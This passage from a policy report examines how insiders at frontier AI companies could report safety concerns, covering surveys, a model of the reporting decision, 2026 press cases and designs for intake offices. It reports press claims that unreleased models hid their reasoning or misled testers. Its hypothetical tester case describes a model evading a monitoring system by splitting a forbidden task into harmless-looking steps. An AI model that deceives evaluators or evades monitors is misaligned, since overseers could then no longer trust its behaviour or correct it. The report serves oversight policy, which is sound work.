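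The question also combined two doubts, so an employee who thought officials would understand her report but lacked the power to act on it would have given the same answer as one who thought they wouldn't understand it. California could improve officials' understanding by hiring experts, but would need new legislation to give them the power to act.

AIWI has also set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and the channels available, and AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. Because respondents don't have to name their employer, AIWI plans to screen out impostors with trivia questions that only insiders could easily answer. It is unclear whether the earlier figure came from the same project.

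AIWI's earlier interviews and survey answers mostly concern channels inside the companies. Some employees suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken whistleblowing training. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that an office would have to overcome much suspicion before it received any reports to use its powers on.

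### Larger surveys

The best large survey on this point dates from 2010, when the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears US federal employees' appeals against dismissal and other penalties, asked tens of thousands of them about reporting wrongdoing. They cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about what might happen to them. This directly supports the idea that people are more likely to report when they expect action. However, it is easier to give a brave answer in a survey than to send a report, and federal employees are much harder to dismiss than most AI researchers.

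*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists confidence that the organisation will address the wrongdoing among the factors that influence whistleblowing, along with the seriousness of the allegation and the availability of a reward. It also describes experimental surveys in which the legal scholars Orly Lobel and Yuval Feldman asked 2,000 employees to predict what they and others would do if an imaginary company were defrauding the government on a construction contract, at some risk to the public. Lobel and Feldman found that offering money could sometimes reduce reporting, which suggests that some people report out of duty and dislike being paid for it.

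A 2020 George Washington University study examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, as AIWI notes. Perhaps their managers acted on reports, which prevented trouble and encouraged more people to report. But well-run companies might have both more reports and fewer fines for other reasons.

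There is less evidence on regulators' follow-up. Beri and Baker argue that an office must process tips well to attract more of them. They cite the legal scholar Alexander Platt on complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips, which at 25,000 tips a year is 500 to 830 tips per person. The SEC still gets many tips, but it also pays large awards, so the total does not show how many people were attracted by the money and how many by the prospect of an investigation.

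### Confidentiality agreements and the cost of reporting

Even an insider who is sure that an office would act may decide against reporting because the personal consequences would be too severe. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office published *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, a study of what makes private-sector workers more or less willing to report. It found that a broad nondisclosure agreement can deter people even if it is unenforceable, because they may not know that it is.

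GAO based this finding on interviews with officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers, not on a survey of workers. The interviewees have seen many cases between them, but they cannot say what proportion of workers stay silent because of an agreement. Two of the specialists said legal fees also deter people, and a worker may need to pay a lawyer just to learn what her agreement allows. Another pointed out that being blacklisted across an industry can be worse than losing one job. That seems especially relevant to frontier AI, where a handful of companies employ most specialists in the field.

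The government can only partly protect workers from retaliation. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases against companies or people for impeding reports and five for retaliation, but it cannot give a dismissed worker her job back. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 laws, can order reinstatement in some cases. Only 23 cases in fiscal 2023 ended with OSHA finding reasonable cause to believe that an employer had retaliated, while another 868 ended in a settlement. These figures, from GAO, leave out failed complaints, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. They do suggest that workers who win something usually get a settlement rather than a public finding in their favor.

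Workers also learn about the risks of reporting from what happens to their colleagues. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she had objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell whether this is true, and those colleagues may assume that she was dismissed for objecting. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October probably had a similar effect.

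### A simple model of the decision

In a simple model, an insider reports if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that her report leads to effective action, V is the value she places on that action, and c is the personal harm she expects from reporting. All three are her own estimates, so a nondisclosure agreement that no court would enforce still raises c if she believes it is enforceable.

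The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an insider reports directly to a body with enforcement powers. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it will understand the danger. If it does, there is a 0.6 chance that its powers cover the case, and if they do, a 0.7 chance that it will act in time. Multiplying these gives p, the overall chance that the body will act in time, as about 0.34.

Suppose she reports to a referral-only body instead, and there is a 0.5 chance that a second body takes the case. If everything else stays the same, p falls to 0.17. If c is 0.3V, she would report directly, because 0.34 is more than 0.3, but she would not report to the referral-only body. She would if reporting to that body were safer, perhaps because it is better at keeping her name confidential, and c fell to 0.1V.

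The weakest step limits p the most. If the enforcing body hired enough experts to understand every report, p would rise only to 0.42. Widening its powers instead, to cover 90 percent of the dangers it understood, would raise p to 0.50. If a rushed release cut the chance of acting in time from 0.7 to 0.2, p would fall to about 0.10, and an insider who stood to lose 0.3V by reporting would stay silent even if she could report directly.

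An insider is more willing to report a graver danger. If V doubles and what she stands to lose by reporting stays the same, c is 0.15V instead of 0.3V. She would then be just willing to report even to the referral-only body, where p is 0.17.

Insiders differ in what they stand to lose by reporting. Suppose 1,000 insiders each know of a danger, and their losses (c) from reporting directly are spread evenly between zero and V. Going to the referral-only body instead would cut each person's c by two-thirds. Each insider chooses the route with the larger value of p × V minus c, or stays silent if that value isn't positive for either route.

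| Routes available | Insiders who report | Reports that lead to effective action |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing body only | 336 | 113 |
| Referral-only body only | 504 | 85 |
| Both | 504 | 127 |

On its own, the referral-only body attracts 50% more reports than the enforcing body but produces less action. It works best alongside the enforcing body. When both exist, 168 people report who would otherwise have stayed silent, while another 84 switch from the enforcing body to the safer referral-only body, which halves their chance of getting action. The new reports outweigh that loss here, but only by 14 cases.

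The result depends heavily on the second body's willingness to take cases. If the chance of that were 0.2 instead of 0.5, nobody in this example would choose the referral-only body over the enforcing one. But insiders choose based on what they believe the chance is. If they thought it was 0.5 when it was really 0.2, the same 84 people would switch, and the number of cases acted on would fall from 113 to about 102. A referral-only body that does not disclose its results could therefore do harm by attracting people who had a better option.

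### Duty and other omissions

The model's most important omission is moral duty. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to have some moral motive, while money played a part in 27 percent of cases. Whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as principled, but the researchers tried to allow for that by comparing several accounts of each case. A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to gain a share of any money recovered, also found that their leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

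Someone who feels a duty to report may do so even if she expects nothing to happen. The model can include this duty as d, the value she places on having reported at all, so that she reports if p × V + d is greater than c. If d is 0.2V, the referral-only body would draw a report even with c at its original 0.3V, since 0.17V + 0.2V = 0.37V. Because duty may bring many reports to weak offices, a large number of reports is not good evidence that people expect an office to act.

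The model also treats reporting as a single choice, but most people try several recipients. An insider might begin with her manager because that is easy, then decide from the response whether to go further. If her manager doesn't respond, she could lower her estimate of p for every later recipient, or she could become angry enough to call a journalist.

Social pressure also discouraged 47 to 77 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, though it probably weakens once several colleagues have spoken up. Beri and Baker had the impression that whistleblowers were often too distressed to think clearly, and half of the 26 people in the pharmaceutical study reported stress-related health problems. People this distressed are unlikely to decide whether to report by estimating three probabilities and multiplying them.

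### Insiders who went public in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, explained his resignation from Anthropic in a statement on X in early September 2026. On 5 October he told New York City Council that he thought humanity would probably lose control of AI on its current path, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. He wanted developers to slow down to give researchers time to find ways to control advanced models.

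Probably no office could have acted on this warning, because Coxon was criticising how a whole industry works, and an investigator would have needed a particular model or decision to investigate. The City Council cannot stop a training run either, but a hearing gave him an audience of lawmakers and reporters. He also risked less than a current employee would have, because he had already left his job. Several current and former employees of AI companies later voiced similar concerns. His example may have encouraged them, or they may have been reacting to the same events, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

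On 24 November the news site Axios published warnings from mostly anonymous people, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some wanted to halt training, while others thought the companies could fix the problem. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reported sources' claims that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations during tests. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reported that some employees also felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

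The reaction was quick. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. No confidential office can promise an insider that kind of attention within days. But nobody had to stop or test anything as a result, whereas a regulator could order such action.

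Anonymity reduces the risk of talking to a journalist, though perhaps by less than people hope. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and email, and used it to identify which employees had access to leaked information.

AIWI has also collected 22 cases of insiders raising concerns at AI and big technology companies. Six people gave their names, and all had tried an internal channel first. Journalists reported the other 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 without naming the insiders. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing named disclosure. That may be true of cases that become public, but the collection cannot include warnings that officials received and kept confidential.

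Nobody can infer from the Axios sources that insiders have given up on official channels, because the press coverage would have been the same however many people reported confidentially to an attorney general or the AI Office in that period. Some of the Axios sources may also have made confidential reports. An insider whose confidential report worked would have had little reason to call a reporter, so the public cases probably over-represent people whom official channels failed. California's first annual figures, due from January 2027, should give a partial count for one office, but they will not show how many people considered reporting and decided against it.

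## An intake system for safety reports from frontier developers

A government that wants insiders to report their concerns could choose among four designs for the office that receives them: a prosecutor's office with technical advisers, an AI regulator with its own reporting channel, a specialist intake office to which an enforcement body must respond by law, and a confidential learning system that imposes no penalties. New York's Attorney General comes close to the first design, and the European AI Office is an existing example of the second. The other two have long been used in other fields but are still only proposals for frontier AI.

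*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs to make good use of a developer's safety information: the ability to keep it confidential, the expertise to understand it, adequate resources and legal authority to respond, and impartiality. The list was written for reports from companies, but an insider needs the same things from the office that receives her report. She also needs that office to move quickly and to be able to act on a danger even when no law has been broken.

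### A prosecutor with technical advisers

A prosecutor can start work on the day a report arrives, demand documents and ask a judge for an order. Even the prospect of an investigation can help preserve evidence. Mondaq warned companies that the New York Attorney General's appeal to AI workers may oblige them to keep documents if they reasonably expect her to investigate. That makes it harder for a company to lawfully delete an unfavorable test result.

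Technical advisers can explain the test result to the lawyers, but the lawyers still have to find a violation. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an employee who discloses that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks these harms would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A prosecutor might have a case if the company had advertised the model as safe for vulnerable people, but the case would be much weaker without a claim like that.

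She would also need a court order to halt anything. The draft Great American AI Act would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, according to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence*. But the draft appears to tie this power to its transparency duties, so a judge might only order the company to publish a missing document.

This design suits reports of a clear legal wrong, such as a false public statement or a violation of a safety framework. An elected prosecutor doesn't depend on AI companies, but she may prefer cases that she can win and that voters will understand. A dispute about how a model behaved in a test is often hard to win and hard for voters to understand.

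### A regulator with its own channel

European law allows a regulator to act on risk alone, so it can examine a dangerous model before anyone knows whether the developer has broken a rule. In the United States, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under this duty, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products.

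That would help a whistleblower, because officials could ask the company to show that a safeguard works and would not have to prove that it doesn't. How much it would help depends largely on the meaning of "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

A regulator's experts are likely to come from the companies it supervises, or to hope to work for them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists contributors and advisers who have since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves don't show that anyone is biased, and government needs people who know the field. But an insider might reasonably want to know whether a former colleague of her boss will read her report.

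The design suits technical warnings that testing could confirm or refute, including warnings about models that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective help with conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out conventional explosives, but a regulator with a broad remit could still investigate.

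### An intake office tied to an enforcer

A specialist intake office would receive reports, protect the people who sent them, and refer each case to a body required to respond. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal law on AI whistleblowers include a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office. It points out that federal statutes on rail and road transport already direct agencies to set up such processes, so Congress could follow an existing legal model.

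Companies worry that a reporting channel will leak their secrets. To address this, the institute suggests that the law could protect only reports made to one designated office that can handle them securely. Fewer people would then see those secrets, but a worker would depend entirely on that office. If it ignored her and she told a member of Congress, she could lose her protection. A less restrictive rule would keep the confidential files in the designated office but let her tell other officials what kind of danger she had reported and when.

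The office could also limit what each recipient sees. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers disclose dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be the best recipients in their fields. The office could likewise send a biosecurity agency the results of a pathogen test without details of the model's design.

This design suits workers who don't know which body is responsible, and people whom existing channels tend to leave out, such as contractors and outside evaluators. But the office can achieve only as much as the enforcer that acts on its referrals. If no enforcer has authority over dangers that break no law, even a perfect referral about one will be refused.

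### A learning system without penalties

A learning system collects mistakes and near misses so that others can avoid them, as NASA's does in aviation. AI has little like this. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports, but these concern tangible harms from AI systems already in use, not near misses or expected dangers.

One proposal is a wider exchange in which developers would report safety information to government and to each other. A company would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own. Rivals could get versions without the reporting developer's name, while trusted government bodies would get the full reports. The law could also protect companies from liability arising from what they reported, as some environmental and financial rules do.

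This addresses a real objection to giving receiving bodies more power, that people talk less freely to someone who can punish them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. An engineer who switched off a monitoring system by mistake might also keep quiet if her report could get her employer fined.

A learning system, which promises that nobody will be penalized over a report, suits honest mistakes and near misses that may recur at several companies. An insider who accuses her managers of hiding a danger has reason to report elsewhere, because she isn't seeking leniency for herself and the promise would also protect them. The system would need an exception for imminent dangers and crimes, and its staff would have to explain that exception before anyone reported.

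| | Prosecutor with advisers | Regulator | Intake office tied to an enforcer | Learning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Advisers explain, lawyers decide | Own technical staff | Enough to sort reports | Specialist analysts |
| Independence | From companies, less so from politics | At risk if staff move to and from companies | Depends on who can dismiss its head | Good if it is separate from the enforcer |
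| Secrecy | Good until a case reaches court | Good until the developer sees the findings | Good, but each referral adds readers | Good for names, weaker in small teams |
| Speed | Can act at once, but often has no deadline | Testing takes time | Adds a step, which the law can limit | Not built for emergencies |
| Lawful dangers | Weak | Strong if the law covers risk itself | Same as the enforcer's | Can warn about them |
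| Power to halt | Through a court | Direct, if the law grants it | The enforcer's | None |

### A release ten days away

Suppose a tester at a San Francisco evaluation firm is examining an unreleased model under contract with a large frontier developer. In 6 of 200 runs, the model splits a forbidden task into small steps that the developer's monitoring system scores as harmless. The model's written reasoning mentions the monitoring system. The developer replies that the result is a quirk of the test. On Monday 1 February 2027, the tester decides to tell the authorities. The developer plans to release the model on Thursday 11 February.

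SB 53 does not protect her because she is an outside evaluator, and her firm's contract with the developer probably restricts what she can disclose. An employee responsible for managing the same risk could qualify for protection, but would still need reasonable cause to believe that this model could contribute to harm on the scale the law requires.

The developer might also have to report the behaviour to California as a critical safety incident, but it could argue that the test was designed to provoke that behaviour. It could not make this argument if the model did the same thing during ordinary work inside the company.

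The calendar assumes that the developer discovers the behaviour on 1 February and that each reporting duty applies. It also includes two older referral systems that she could not use, to show how their timetables would fit.

| Date in 2027 | What is due |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February | Developer's 24-hour report in California, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 4 February | Developer's 72-hour report in New York |
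| Wednesday 10 February | European AI Office confirms that it has her report |
| **Thursday 11 February** | **Planned release** |
| Monday 15 February | An office on Ireland's timetable passes her report on |
| Tuesday 16 February | Developer's ordinary 15-day report in California |
| Friday 19 February | European AI Office says whether it is competent |
| Thursday 18 March | An office on the US Office of Special Counsel's timetable decides whether to refer her report |
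| Start of May | European AI Office tells her about any follow-up |

This calendar doesn't require anyone to decide anything about the release before it happens. The two early reports come from the developer and may contain little. According to Goodwin (2025), a Californian incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the test logs. The 24-hour report might also go to an ordinary police force, which would struggle to judge a monitoring failure.

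The recipients that could act in time are those with no deadline, including the attorneys general of California and New York, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Congress. Of these, only the attorneys general have a realistic chance of getting a court order within ten days. California's Office of Emergency Services also has no deadline for a report from the public, but it cannot order a delay.

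The options open to California's Attorney General would depend on the developer's own safety framework. If the framework promised not to release a model that could evade monitoring, he could argue that the release would be unlawful and ask a judge to stop it. He might question the company the day after reading the logs and be in court the following week. If the framework promised only to "consider" monitoring results, he could probably only warn the company that claiming its monitoring worked would be misleading. The company might then delay the release or just delete the claim.

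The European AI Office could move faster than its own timetable and question the developer immediately. It would be unlikely to finish an evaluation in ten days, and it would have weaker grounds to intervene if the developer was not about to release the model in Europe. However, it could justify an evaluation even if the developer had not broken a promise.

An intake office might recognise the problem on the first day and find the right enforcer, but on Ireland's timetable those steps could take all ten days. A learning system could usefully warn other developers that their monitors might have the same weakness, but the release would still go ahead. The best recipient in this case would be a regulator with the power to order a short delay, but the United States has no such regulator.

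Some pending bills would create an intake system for these reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on 10 February that lasted until 27 March. But 6 suspicious runs out of 200 may not prove an imminent catastrophe, so the secretary might still lack the grounds to act. According to WLRN, the bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power would also require developers to maintain ways of suspending their systems.

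Delaying a release is at least technically simple, since the developer only has to wait. Once it releases a model that anyone can download, no shutdown order can retrieve the copies. That is a good reason to give officials the modest power to delay a release, and not just the drastic power to order a shutdown afterwards.

### How much evidence a short halt needs

Companies have reason to fear that a regulator will stop their work over one tester's mistake. Ziosi describes a similar dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. For a single release, the length of the delay matters a lot.

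In a simple model, a halt is worth its cost if q × H is greater than n × C, where q is the chance that the warning is right, H is the harm the halt would prevent if it is, n is the length of the halt in days, and C is the cost per day. Suppose H is $1 billion and C is $10 million. A 10-day halt costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. That threshold rises to 45 percent for a 45-day halt and 90 percent for a 90-day halt.

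These numbers are invented, and the model ignores, among other things, the chance that a halt won't prevent the harm or that a rival will release something worse in the meantime. The formula also gives officials an incentive to exaggerate H, because a large enough value can justify stopping a project on almost any rumour. A sensible law would therefore require, however grave the alleged danger, some evidence that another expert can check, such as logs or a test that officials can repeat.

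The law could then allow a short order on moderate evidence and require better evidence for an extension. Companies should be able to challenge the order quickly. Reuters reported that the Senate negotiators were considering giving companies a right to do so in federal court. In the ten-day case, a short order would give officials time to repeat the 200 runs with access to the monitor's records. If the tester was wrong, the developer would lose some days but keep the product.

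### Rules that could make referral work

If legislators chose an intake office, they would need to prevent the delays and silence that have weakened referral elsewhere, and six rules would help. The deadlines in the table are suggestions for urgent cases.

| Rule | Suggested limit in an urgent case | Tested elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| The second body accepts or refuses | 48 hours after referral | Yes, in Ireland, with seven days to object |
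| A refused case goes back to the intake office | The same day | Yes, in Ireland, where the Commissioner can overrule an objection |
| One protected identity across all bodies | From the first contact | Only in part; the European AI Office needs consent to share a name |
| Feedback to the reporter | 24 hours after each decision | Yes, in South Korea and the EU, but much more slowly |
| An urgent track | Starts when the report arrives | For companies' incident reports, but only a proposal for AI insiders |
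| A further recipient if nothing happens | Day eight | In part; the US Office of Special Counsel can tell Congress about an overdue reply |

If the second body does not respond, it should be treated as having accepted the case, so that it cannot refuse a case by leaving it unread. A body that accepts a report should also have to examine the evidence and reply, since an Irish recipient can accept a report and close it after an initial assessment. A body that refuses should have to explain why and, if it can, name a better recipient.

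The intake office should stay responsible for a case until another body accepts it. The law also has to name a body that cannot refuse, or a difficult case may keep returning to the intake office. That body would need authority over dangers that break no law. A "substantial and specific danger" could reasonably define its remit, because federal law has used the phrase for decades and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. If the same words also defined protected disclosures, a worker could qualify for an investigation and for job protection under the same test.

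The reporter would have a single case number, which every body would use to identify her. Each body would question her through the intake office's secure inbox and would learn her name only if she agreed. Her legal protection should follow the case, so that she keeps it when the office sends her report to someone she could not have approached herself. The developer might still guess who she was if only a few people had seen the test.

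The case number would also help officials recognize when several offices have received the same report. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, and Connecticut has adopted a narrower one on internal reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A worried tester might write to several states and to the EU. Without a shared number, officials who compared reports could mistake one warning for several independent ones and think the evidence was stronger than it was.

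One office could then lead on each case while the others waited. California already does something similar for companies. Under SB 53, a developer can be treated as having met the state's incident-reporting duty if it follows a designated alternative (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Some duplication is still useful because a second office can step in if the first does nothing, but the two shouldn't run identical investigations at the same time.

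An urgent track would attract people who want a quick answer to an ordinary complaint, so the intake form could ask what will happen, on what date, and whether anyone could reverse it. A duty officer could then decide within hours and move weaker cases to the normal queue. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53, so the state could build this in early.

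The tester could be told whether a body had accepted her case and whether it expected to decide before the release, without learning anything else about an investigation. If every body refused, she would still have time to try someone else.

The further recipient could be a governor or a legislative committee. They might not be able to stop the release alone, but they could ask the enforcer why it had not decided. The intake office should forward the case automatically, since a frightened reporter may not want to start again.

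Under these rules, the tester's report would arrive on Monday 1 February and reach an enforcer on Tuesday. The enforcer would have to accept or refuse it by Thursday. If it accepted, it could demand the monitor's records by Friday, repeat the test over the weekend and decide by Tuesday 9 February. The developer would then have two days to go to court before the planned release. If the enforcer refused on Thursday, the case would go on Friday to the body that could not refuse it.

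No country has tried this timetable for AI. It might fail because the developer was slow to give access to the model, or because the test took longer than a weekend. The enforcer would then need the power to order a short delay. Otherwise, it would know about the danger but be unable to hold back the release.

### Staff, advice and mistaken reports

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide to legislation, comes closest to a specification for such an office. Ganz and Koch write that an agency with the power to act is as important as whistleblower protection. They want any agency that receives AI reports to have technical expertise or ready access to it, keep reports and names confidential, and accept anonymous disclosures. They also want it to publish how many cases it receives, how they end and how long they take. Independent fact-finders would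 oversee investigations, with clear deadlines and a chance for the whistleblower to contribute.

The guide cites the EU Directive's limits of seven days for acknowledgement and three months for feedback. These are useful minimum standards for routine cases, but in the ten-day case the tester could wait until 8 February for an acknowledgement and until May for an answer. The guide also has no rule for cases that one agency refers to another, so its proposals and the six referral rules would complement each other.

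Ganz and Koch say that without deadlines, whistleblowers tend to expect no action, and they call this expectation the primary deterrent to reporting. That may overstate its importance, since fear of retaliation was about as common among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. But deadlines are easier to adopt than most of the alternatives, and an office can publish whether it meets them.

The guide advises against a law protecting disclosures to the public, because such a law would be unprecedented in the United States, but it recommends protecting disclosures to Congress. A member of Congress would therefore be a more realistic additional recipient than a newspaper, though a newspaper might get a faster reaction.

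Beri and Baker studied how to attract reports but did not cover how to process them. Their recommendations include ample staff and funding, anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform, and strong cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is particularly important because an office that stores warnings about unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies. They also propose press releases and compulsory training to make workers aware of the office, and public endorsements from officials and industry leaders, though an endorsement from a chief executive might reassure some employees and make others suspicious.

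The number of reports is a poor guide to how many staff an AI office needs. If the office received about 400 reports a year, as Ireland's Commissioner did in 2025, the SEC's ratio of staff to tips would give it less than one full-time employee. That person would have to understand biology, cybersecurity, model behaviour and law, and would have no cover when on leave. Two specialists in each field would make eight people, which still seems modest for reports that could concern thousands of lives.

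Some of those reports will be wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 400 are accurate warnings of serious danger, and that the intake staff pass on 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. The enforcer would then receive 18 accurate warnings and 19 mistaken ones. If it checked them independently and equally well, it would be left with about 16 accurate warnings and one mistaken one. Together, the two checks would reject about four of the 20 accurate warnings, so the office should keep the reports it rejects and look at them again if someone else describes the same problem.

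Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than the chance that one succeeds. If companies expect penalties whether or not they obey the rules, they have less reason to obey them. An office should be willing to hear weak reports, but an enforcer should be slow to punish anyone based on them. Ganz and Koch would protect a worker if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing, so she would not lose her job over an honest mistake.

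Beri and Baker also suggest an advice body that could guide people through the reporting process and determine whether they had reasonable cause to report. The Dutch House for Whistleblowers already separates its advisers from its investigators. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The tester could use a service like that to ask whether 6 evasions in 200 runs was unusual.

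A formal finding that she had reasonable cause would be more valuable if courts gave it some weight in a later dispute with her employer or the developer. A refusal would be riskier, because the advisers might not have seen all the evidence, and she might abandon an accurate warning after an official told her it was too weak. It would be safer to let the advice body confirm that a report qualifies but not rule that it doesn't. In urgent cases, advice would also have to come within a day. At the Dutch House, where the wait averaged three weeks in December 2025, the model would have been on the market before the tester spoke to anyone.
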